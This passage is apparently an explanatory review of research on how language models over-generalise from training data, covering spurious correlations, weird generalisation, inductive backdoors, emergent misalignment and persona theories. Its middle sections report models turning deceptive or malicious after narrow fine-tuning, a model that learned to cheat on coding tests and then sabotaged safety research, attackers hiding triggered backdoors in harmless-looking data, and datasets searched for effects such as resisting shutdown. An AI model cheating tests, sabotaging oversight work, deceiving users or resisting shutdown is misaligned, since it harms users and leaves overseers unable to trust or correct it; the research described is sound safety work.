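Shaib and colleagues also designed a benchmark for models whose training they did not control. It uses FlanV2, a training collection built by inserting examples into fixed instructions. One of its tasks is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers tried every available instruction on each tweet. They counted instructions that led to the right label as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. They dropped tweets that the model labelled correctly under every instruction. They then reworded the instructions with synonyms, antonyms, nonsense or a new structure, and compared the two groups.

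With synonyms, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both domains with synonyms, but fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o again did worse cross-domain, while Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy hardly changed (with synonyms, 84% in-domain and 81% cross-domain). Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's steady scores as a sign that it had memorised the examples.

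The comparison is biased because the model's own failures determine which instructions count as cross-domain. An instruction that confuses a model will probably confuse it again after a few words are swapped for synonyms, whether or not the model links the template to a subject. The samples may also be very small. All of Llama's in-domain scores on the tweets are multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, as they would be with six and nine prompts.

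Of these models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the relevant datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the current leading systems. They also found that links between structure and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

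### Whether the training method matters

Fine-tuning on correct answers is one of several ways to post-train a model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted false correlations in the training data for three post-training methods and compared the results.

The experiments covered two kinds of flaw in the training data. Feature ambiguity means that more than one feature of the examples could explain the right output, as when all the code in a training set is in Spanish. Distributional narrowness means that the examples cover too little of the range of cases to show where a rule stops applying. For example, a model trained on arithmetic problems whose answers are all below 100 might learn that answers are small.

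The three methods use different kinds of examples:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an approved answer and raises that answer's probability.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers that carry a label of good or bad.

DPO tries to increase the quantity

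Δ = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. If both answers end with the same stock phrase, making the phrase twice as likely doubles both probabilities and leaves Δ unchanged. DPO therefore has no direct reason to teach the phrase, but SFT would teach it along with everything else in the approved answer. This advantage disappears if the phrase appears only in preferred answers, because DPO then rewards it.

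Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama 3 models of three sizes on data with the false link planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The tasks covered mathematical reasoning, instructions with constraints, and questions about supplied documents. Raising the share of these examples usually reduced accuracy. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics, while SFT did better on questions about documents.

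No method was best in every case, so a developer cannot protect a model from false cues just by switching methods. Going by the argument about stock phrases, it probably matters whether the bad examples contain the same cue as the good ones, which depends on how the developer collected the examples.

### Which of two cues a model learns

It would be useful to predict which of two features a model will follow when both fit the training data equally well. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the post with the Spanish code classifier, extends that experiment to 37 features of text, including the language of a passage, its tone, whether it contains a lie and whether it gives harmful advice. The author fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages in which two features always occurred together, then tested it on passages in which they did not. The author ran 1,326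 of these tests, covering each usable pair of features in both orientations.

The author gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

margin(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The margin is the average log-odds that the model follows feature A rather than feature B. Each feature has a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts the margin, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If A has strength 5 and B has strength 2, the margin is 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of A. Strengths estimated with one pair left out predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time.

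Language was among the strongest features, as was leetspeak, spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So if the lies used to train a lie-detecting filter happen to share a style, the filter will probably learn the style. The ranking fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks favour features that are easy to extract, since a passage's language shows in nearly every word, while recognising a lie requires knowing the facts. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness was a stronger feature, but the overall ranking was similar.

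Strength does not fully explain which feature the model learns. The model learned to sort by mood when the training data contrasted confident, happy passages with hedged, sad ones, but by confidence when the data contrasted confident, sad passages with hedged, happy ones. The author could not find out why. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it.

An automated research system ran much of this work, and the author did not review its code in detail. The author is about 80% confident that the overall account is correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

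### One mechanism for sound and false inferences

In the experiments above, the prompt contained the false cue. Huang and colleagues instead taught models arbitrary pairs of facts about invented people, such as Parisians who program in Java, and left the cue out of the test question. The model had to recall from training that Raul, one of the invented people, lives in Paris before it could conclude anything from that fact.

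The 100 people fell into five groups of 20, and the training data gave the second fact for four people in each group. These are the average ranks of the expected answer for the other 16, where 0 is best and guessing would average 2:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
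| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

None of the models consistently resisted learning the false correlations. Qwen 2 largely failed to learn the associations with wrong languages and with programming languages, but it learned the links between sports and music better than three of the other models. Gemma 2 learned to associate people in Paris with speaking Mandarin almost as well as with speaking French, even though it must have learned otherwise in pre-training.

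Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, and reported the one with the best test result for each model and pairing. The table therefore shows how well the models can learn a false link, so an ordinary fine-tuning run might teach it less well. They also tried a harder version with 500 real people, pairing ten birthplaces at random with ten sports. The average ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30, against 4.5 for guessing among ten sports, but the results for some models varied widely between runs.

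### Why training fills in the missing fact

Huang and colleagues explain this with a very small model that has a single attention layer, the component that combines information from different words. Its knowledge amounts to a table of weights W, with a row for each possible answer and a column for each person and each relation. The score of an answer a to a question about person s and relation r is

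score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

For example, the model's score for "Java" as Raul's language is the weight linking Raul to Java plus the weight linking "codes in" to Java. The training data doesn't include which language Raul uses, so training never directly sets the first weight. The model's answer for Raul depends on the value of that weight after training.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, store this table as two matrices, called output and value, and multiply them to get it. If the matrices are large enough, their product can represent exactly the same tables as storing the table directly. But many different tables fit the training data, and the one that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards depends on whether the table is stored directly or as two matrices.

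If the model stores the table directly, training favours the table with the smallest sum of squared weights. If it instead stores the table as a product of two matrices, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the separate patterns that add up to the table, so training in this case favours tables made from a few shared patterns.

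A reduced example shows the difference. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, Alice programs in Java, and each known fact has a weight of 1:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0, so a model that stores the table directly learns no association between Raul and Java. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. With x = 1 the two columns are identical, and a single pattern, "Parisian who uses Java", describes both people. A model that stores two matrices therefore fills in the false fact because this makes the table simpler.

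Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for the small model. Suppose training gives the second fact for m₁ people in each group and withholds it for m₂. Under certain regularity conditions, the expected answer for the people in the second set beats every other answer by at least

min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

on a scale where the margin for facts in the training data is at least 1. With four people and 16, as in the experiment on large models, the guaranteed margin is 0.5. With one and 99, it is still about 0.1. This would explain why a handful of examples can be enough. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the link is causal, so the same calculation applies to French and to Java. For a model that stores the table directly, the expected answer has no lead over the other answers of its kind.

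They confirmed the contrast by training both versions on facts about 80 artificial people in groups of four, giving the second fact for only one person in each group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices could supply the missing facts.

The proof assumes that the model pays fixed, equal attention to the person and the relation, and Huang and colleagues leave the extension to deeper networks for future work. It also assumes that the small model has no earlier knowledge. That is probably why it does not predict the most obvious result in the table, that large models learned the true link more easily than the false ones. It also does not explain why Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 differed so much on the same data. The proof does give a good reason to expect false inferences when training is working normally.

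### From planted links to real training data

All of these datasets are artificial, and most of the planted links are unusually consistent. Writers don't normally use one sentence structure only for countries and another only for film directors. A more realistic approach is to start with real training data, change one link and retrain the model.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) planted a false correlation in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. Starting the model's answer with "Okay" makes it more likely to reason its way to a correct solution. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for mid-training, a late stage of training before post-training, and retrained the model. "Chicken" then worked as a cue for reasoning too. Given a factorisation problem and an answer that began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved the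 problem. A version trained on the unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead.

The old cue, "Okay", still improved accuracy after the edit because the model had linked it with reasoning before mid-training. A developer who removes a false link from one stage of training may find that the model had already learned it in an earlier stage.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for correlations that nobody had planted on purpose. They studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers published its full post-training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the assumption in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

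To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer true claims when the researchers used fewer of the examples or added questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out the rest of that set also made the model reject true claims less often.

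Another accidental link was harmless but far more common. The phrase "I hope it is correct" appeared in over 100,000 answers to two-part mathematics problems, or 93% of the answers to such problems, and Tülu 3 learned to use it. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the training data, the models never used it, and mixing examples with and without it changed how often they did.

These results show that real post-training data contain accidental links that can cause errors, but not how common those links are. Murray and colleagues mostly began with strange behaviour and searched the data for its source, so they would have missed any link that had not yet produced a visible error. Their retraining also left out reinforcement learning, which had strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others in no clear pattern.

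Experiments with planted links cannot show how common harmful links are, because the researchers decide how many links there are and how often each one holds. These experiments also mainly measure the error the researchers expected, so they could miss wider changes in behaviour such as weird generalisation. To estimate how common harmful links are, someone would have to sample correlations from real training data without knowing which had caused problems, then retrain the model to test each one. That would be expensive even for Tülu 3, and outsiders cannot do it for models whose training data are secret.

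## Experiments in which narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues use the term "weird generalisation" for cases where fine-tuning on a very narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. The problem comes from how far the model extends what it learned, not from a false link planted in the data.

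### Old names for birds

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026 that the team came across its best-known case while investigating something else. Each training example was a request to name a bird species, followed by a bird's name. The 208 names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", came from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1838) and have since fallen out of use, though the birds still exist.

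Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples for three epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It sometimes wrote in a period style and expressed period views about men and women.

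The association behind these answers is sound, since someone who calls a bird by one of these names in a book probably did live in the nineteenth century. The model over-applies it when a person today asks how many states there are. The answers also imply different dates, because the United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already decades old. Betley and colleagues therefore describe the change as a set of behaviours that share only the assumption of a nineteenth-century setting and don't necessarily form one coherent character.

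Other narrow datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues also showed that an attacker could exploit the effect using examples that each look harmless, and could make the resulting behaviour appear only when a trigger is present.

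Evans calls the bird result "not a fully reliable effect", because it appears in only some models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. They asked each fine-tuned model ten general questions, and another language model judged whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona. They found this judge lenient, so the true rates may be lower than reported.

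In the rerun, every request for an old name began with the name Michael. After training on 600 such examples alone, the models gave nineteenth-century answers to at most 10% of the questions that mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same request and received a name from Audubon's book that is still in use. The rate of nineteenth-century answers to questions mentioning Michael rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, but stayed low for other names.

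Longer training alone does not explain the rise. When Gemma trained for just as long on just as many examples, but only 100 of them used old bird names, the rate was 7.7%. In sets of 5,000 examples, using only current names or only old names gave a rate of at most 4.9%. Mixing in general instructions instead of current bird names had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. When all the data consist of Michael asking for birds and getting old names, training can tie the old-fashioned style either to the task of naming birds or to Michael. The task makes up more of the input, so tying the style to the task takes a smaller change to the model. A general question doesn't ask for a bird, so the style doesn't appear. The current names show that the task alone does not call for the style, which leaves Michael as the cue. Their formula for the share of the trait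 that appears on a general question containing the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

where n₁ is the number of examples with the trait and n₂ the number of contrasting ones. The value of q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two tasks match, while a and c represent training's resistance to tying the trait to the task and to the cue. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With those values and q = 1, 600 old-name examples give 3% alone and 28% with 20,000 contrasting examples. The direction is right, but the measured rise was much larger, and they offer the formula only as a simplified hypothesis.

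A dataset can look harmless when a developer tests it alone and still change a model's character when added to a larger training mix.

### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is weird generalisation in which the behaviour that spreads is harmful. In a study from earlier in 2025, Evans, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes deceived users, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each.

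The team changed the dataset in two ways to find the cause. When they removed the security holes and kept the rest, the misalignment disappeared. When they kept the holes but had the user ask for them, for example for a computer security class, the misalignment mostly disappeared. It therefore depended on both the insecure code and the lack of a request for it. Inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy, relies on the same difference between requested and unrequested behaviour.

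Evans told 80,000 Hours that models trained on the same data become misaligned to different degrees, and that one model will answer the same question badly on some attempts and well on others. Weaker models showed much less misalignment after training on insecure code. Evans suggests they may not recognise that the code has a security hole or that the user is being deceived. Other narrow datasets, with different kinds of bad behaviour, do cause misalignment in weaker models.

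The team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the outcome. The respondents did not expect the result, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. The survey is modest evidence, but it makes the result harder to dismiss as obvious in hindsight.

The frequency of misaligned answers is less certain. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes several benign datasets that also seemed to cause emergent misalignment in a small model, Qwen3-4B, under the usual scoring method. Reading the answers by hand showed that the method counted several kinds of response as misaligned that do not fit the definition. Published rates may therefore be too high, but this can't easily explain the difference between secure and insecure code, because both were scored the same way.

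The original dataset was artificial, but Anthropic later found a similar result using training closer to what it gives its own models. It trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to the tasks. When researchers had it help with a real codebase for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

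### Why a broad change might be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to use old names for birds and change nothing else. Betley and colleagues explain why it might not in terms of probability. They treat fine-tuning as roughly a choice among characters that could have written the training answers:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the model was to produce that character before fine-tuning. Suppose a modern assistant would give an obsolete name once in 50 answers. The chance that it would do so 208 times in a row is about 10⁻³⁵³, so the data make this character extremely improbable. That leaves a character who lives in the nineteenth century and one who is modern except when naming birds. Both predict the training answers equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. If the first was a thousand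 times as probable before fine-tuning, it still is afterwards, however many more bird names the dataset contains.

Betley and colleagues think the prior favours the first character because the pre-training data included many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, but none who spoke that way only when asked about birds. They also cite an experiment on harmful medical advice in which a narrow version of the bad behaviour needed larger weight changes than a broad version that fitted the training data equally well. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the bird names.

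They explained the result after seeing it, which is easier than predicting it. Their explanation also fits the rerun on small models poorly. With old names alone, those models mostly learned the narrow exception, and Clarke and colleagues assume that tying the style to the task of naming birds is the easy option. Both accounts could be right if larger models have stronger priors about characters, but testing this would require models of different sizes from one family.

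### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, develops the idea of a change of character into a general account of AI assistants. In this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a speech or a story requires predicting what the people in it will say. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

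Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips a security hole into a beginner's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who supplies one for a class is being helpful. The theory therefore accounts for the control in which users asked for insecure code.

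This explanation also makes predictions about training that looks harmless. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. Training the assistant to say it doesn't know the instructions should make it more willing to lie in general, because that reply is false, while training it to say it can't share them should not have this effect.

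Some evidence from models' internal activity supports the theory. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of activity whose strength raises or lowers misaligned behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that the most influential of these patterns is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a pattern the model had already learned.

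A prompt alone can change a model's character, without fine-tuning. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Because its weights had not changed, the model must already have been able to adopt this character.

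The theory is harder to apply to behaviour that resembles no human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the sum was right, told the user it was wrong, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. If so, the model over-applied an association that doesn't obviously belong to any character. They suggest that the model is failing to combine two conflicting facts about the Assistant, that it says "No" to such questions and that it is knowledgeable.

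This defence makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike errors support it and any other error can be explained as the model playing its character badly. The theory also doesn't predict how much training will strengthen each character that fits the data. For example, a malicious person or a sarcastic one could give wrong medical advice, and the two would behave very differently in other situations. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is, including whether a model might have goals of its own apart from the Assistant's. They think much heavier post-training could make the theory less useful.

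### Where the misalignment appears

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code was more likely to give bad answers on some subjects than on others. If the training had simply turned the Assistant into a villain, bad answers should have been about equally likely on every subject. The researchers took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each one was to the average training prompt. After fine-tuning the model, they had another language model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

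Answers were less evil the further the question was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. A correlation of −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that worked best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

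The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the advice resembled them more closely.

Li and colleagues also made models behave badly by instructing them to be evil. In these models, the correlation between distance from the training data and evil averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same questions. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. However, the correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so their average doesn't show that distance is irrelevant in those models.

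These results are good evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against a partial one. Evans describes a fine-tuned model as a mixture that sometimes produces the old helpful persona and sometimes a misaligned one. How often each appears could well depend on how much the prompt resembles the training data.

An experiment with recipes shows that context can sharply limit the effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model on mostly normal recipes, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When they asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A safety test with no questions about the sea would have missed this harmful behaviour.

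### Correlation or character

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks these results can be explained without characters. His *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs* treats the bird names as more evidence that these systems do "statistics without comprehension". It compares the bird-name result with semantic leakage, in which a model told that a man likes yellow becomes more likely to say that he drives a school bus. Marcus argues that models learn correlations between words rather than concepts, often indirect ones between groups of words that tend to occur together. Old bird names would make a model more likely to mention the telegraph through the same kind of correlation.

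Both sides agree that learned correlations produce these results, but they disagree about what the model correlates. An account based on words alone has trouble explaining the control in which users asked for insecure code, because similar code had very different effects depending on whether the user wanted it. It also has trouble explaining why the insecure code affected stronger models more. A defender could answer that the words of the request are part of the correlation, but an account that flexible makes few predictions. The effect of format fits Marcus's view better, since learning from code should not make a malicious character less malicious.

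Other researchers reply that assistants keep a coherent character in many situations unlike their training, which would be surprising if they had learned only superficial correlations. For example, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, expressed moral views close to those of reasonable people even in situations its developers had not planned for. Critics answer that other assistants, such as Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, developed strange characters that nobody intended.

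In a more controlled experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model got a task it preferred or one it strongly disliked. Post-training teaches a model to write the Assistant's replies, so completing the user's message was unfamiliar. In one version, the model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The bias appeared in many of the 50 versions they tried. Before post-training, the model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

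The Assistant's preferences had therefore carried over to an unfamiliar setting, as the reply to Marcus would suggest. But the prediction was wrong, because the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. A stable character can itself cause over-application, and its stability in ordinary use doesn't guarantee that it will persist after training on a few hundred new examples.

### Predicting the side effects of a dataset

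Betley and colleagues offer no general theory of which datasets will have which effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for examples on which such theories could be tested. Its programs generated or selected datasets of about 150 prompts and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and checked for one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The researchers wanted datasets that read like ordinary post-training data and had effects that leading language models failed to predict. The search produced 6,575 datasets, and many had the same effect on models of other sizes and families.

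Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets that varied in how surprising their effects were. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets, so the data contained useful signs that people missed. Because the datasets came from a search that favoured surprising cases, these figures probably understate how predictable ordinary datasets are. They also don't measure how often ordinary datasets have such effects.

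Narrow training has also changed unrelated behaviour in commercial products. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset for teaching business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, it turned out that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. A milder case is the spread of creature metaphors in ChatGPT.

A dataset's effect also depends on the model, so even a reader who understood the dataset perfectly might not be able to predict it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction reversed repeatedly over the course of pre-training. The researchers conjecture that the internal representations linking insecure code to wider bad behaviour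 can suddenly break down or recover between those points. A developer who found a dataset harmless on one version of a model would therefore need to test it again on the next.

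## Tests in which there is no pattern to find

Anyone who can send prompts to a finished model can test it for over-application without knowing how it was trained. One way is to give it an input that contains no valid pattern. Another is to add an irrelevant detail to a question and see whether the answer changes. These tests cover models that people use, and wrong answers are often easy to recognize, but the tests provide much less information about which association produced a wrong answer.

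### Rules for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models 724 series of five whole numbers and asked them to explain the regularity in each in one sentence. The title refers to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than there is. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each explanation fitted the numbers. Calling a series random counted as correct unless the series followed an exact rule.

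GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 answered directly, while o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are reasoning models. These are the shares of explanations that were wrong:

| Type of series | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant difference | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant ratio | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
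| Steadily growing difference | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 64% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Constant difference, one number off by 1 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 84% | 79% | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Constant ratio, one number off by 1 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 89% | 88% | 44% | 74% | 35% |
| Growing difference, one number off by 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 96% | 93% | 36% | 36% | 30% |
| Random but rising | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 93% | 96% | 34% | 44% | 56% |
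| Random | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 92% | 100% | 48% | 57% | 69% |

The reasoning models did much better, but even the best of them gave a false rule for nearly half of the random series.

In a preliminary trial, Ishikawa and colleagues used the random series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. GPT-4.1's answer was that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule produces 2, 33, 9, 40, 16, which matches only the first three numbers. Gemini's rule treated 2 and 33 as exceptions and expressed the other numbers as 3², 5² and 7² + 2. This fits the series, and the researchers counted it as correct, although nobody would expect it to predict the next number.

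Any five numbers fit some contrived rule, so "there is no rule" is not strictly the right answer to a random series. The table therefore counts only explanations that do not fit the numbers, which understates how often the models saw a pattern. Llama 3.3 never described a random series as random, and o3 did so most often, for 28 of the 100 series.

The series with one wrong number come closest to over-application as this report defines it. When given the series 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each number is eight more than the last, but that rule would make the final number 33. Nearly every textbook series that begins 1, 9, 17, 25 continues with 33. A person might also take the 32 for a misprint, but a careful answer would mention it. For a similar series, Gemini pointed out that the fifth number was one greater than the rule would give.

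### Whether the prompt invites the answer

One objection is that the models were only doing what the prompt asked. "Please explain the regularity" implies that there is one, and the prompt did not mention that there might be none. On this view, the test measures a model's tendency to accept a question's premise, and the models might have detected that the numbers were random.

Ishikawa and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with an extra sentence, which told the model that it could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The results for the 100 random series were:

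| Model | False rules, original prompt | False rules, "random" allowed | Called random, original prompt | Called random, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% | 5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| o3 | 48% | 6% | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 70% | 17% | 30% |

The objection is largely right about four of the five models, because most of their false rules disappeared. It is wrong about Gemini, which produced false rules as often as before.

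The extra sentence did not lead the models to call regular series random. Their average accuracy on the three exactly regular types stayed the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the sentence did not work simply by supplying a convenient reply. With the original prompt, the models had on average done better at nearly regular series than at random ones. With the new prompt, all of them except Gemini did worse at the nearly regular series than at the random ones. For example, o3 still gave a wrong explanation for 33% of the series with a constant difference and one wrong number, compared with 6% of the random ones. Allowing models to answer that there is no pattern therefore helps least when an input closely resembles a familiar pattern.

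Some evidence suggests that models give rules they could have rejected. When o3 judged its own 100 answers about random series, it accepted only 52, and Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that it had asserted patterns it could recognise as wrong. But the judging prompt also included a description of how the series had been generated, which o3 did not have when it answered. The result therefore shows that o3 could detect the errors with this help, but not whether it had detected them when it answered.

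The errors are not harmless even where the objection is right. Number puzzles in textbooks almost always have a solution, so a model can learn to answer a request for a rule with a rule. Doing so when the numbers have no rule is itself over-application, with the wording of the request as the cue. People also ask such questions in earnest. A manager who asks why sales fell on Tuesday may not know that the fall was within the usual variation, and so would not think to add that there may be no reason. The objection does change the likely remedy, because a better prompt may be enough for a model that misreads the request but not for one that misreads the numbers.

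Ishikawa and colleagues did not give the series to people, so their results cannot show whether the models are more prone to this error than people are.

### Causes where the data show none

A test can avoid part of this objection by making "no effect" one of the possible answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, did so with a standard task from psychology. They wrote 1,000 lists of between 20 and 100 patients, stating for each patient whether they had taken a treatment and whether they had recovered. In every list, the treatment made no difference. For example:

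| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The relevant quantity is the recovery rate with the pill minus the rate without it:

40/100 − 40/100 = 0

Someone who looks only at the top row sees 40 people who took the pill and got better. The models had to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". The median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correct rating was zero, which GPT-4o mini gave in 0% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 20.5%.

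Knowledge of medicine doesn't explain these ratings. Some lists were about real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model could reasonably rate as effective despite the data. But the ratings were, if anything, slightly higher for lists that used invented diseases and treatments.

The rating scale is a more serious problem. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers, and the only correct answer here was an extreme one. A model might also choose 50 because it is unsure. Including lists in which the treatment really worked would have helped, because a model that gave 50 to a useless drug and 95 to a good one would at least be responding to the evidence. The study also had no human participants. People make the same mistake in similar experiments, but Carro and colleagues consider the methods too different for a fair comparison. All three models are now old,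 and none was a reasoning model.

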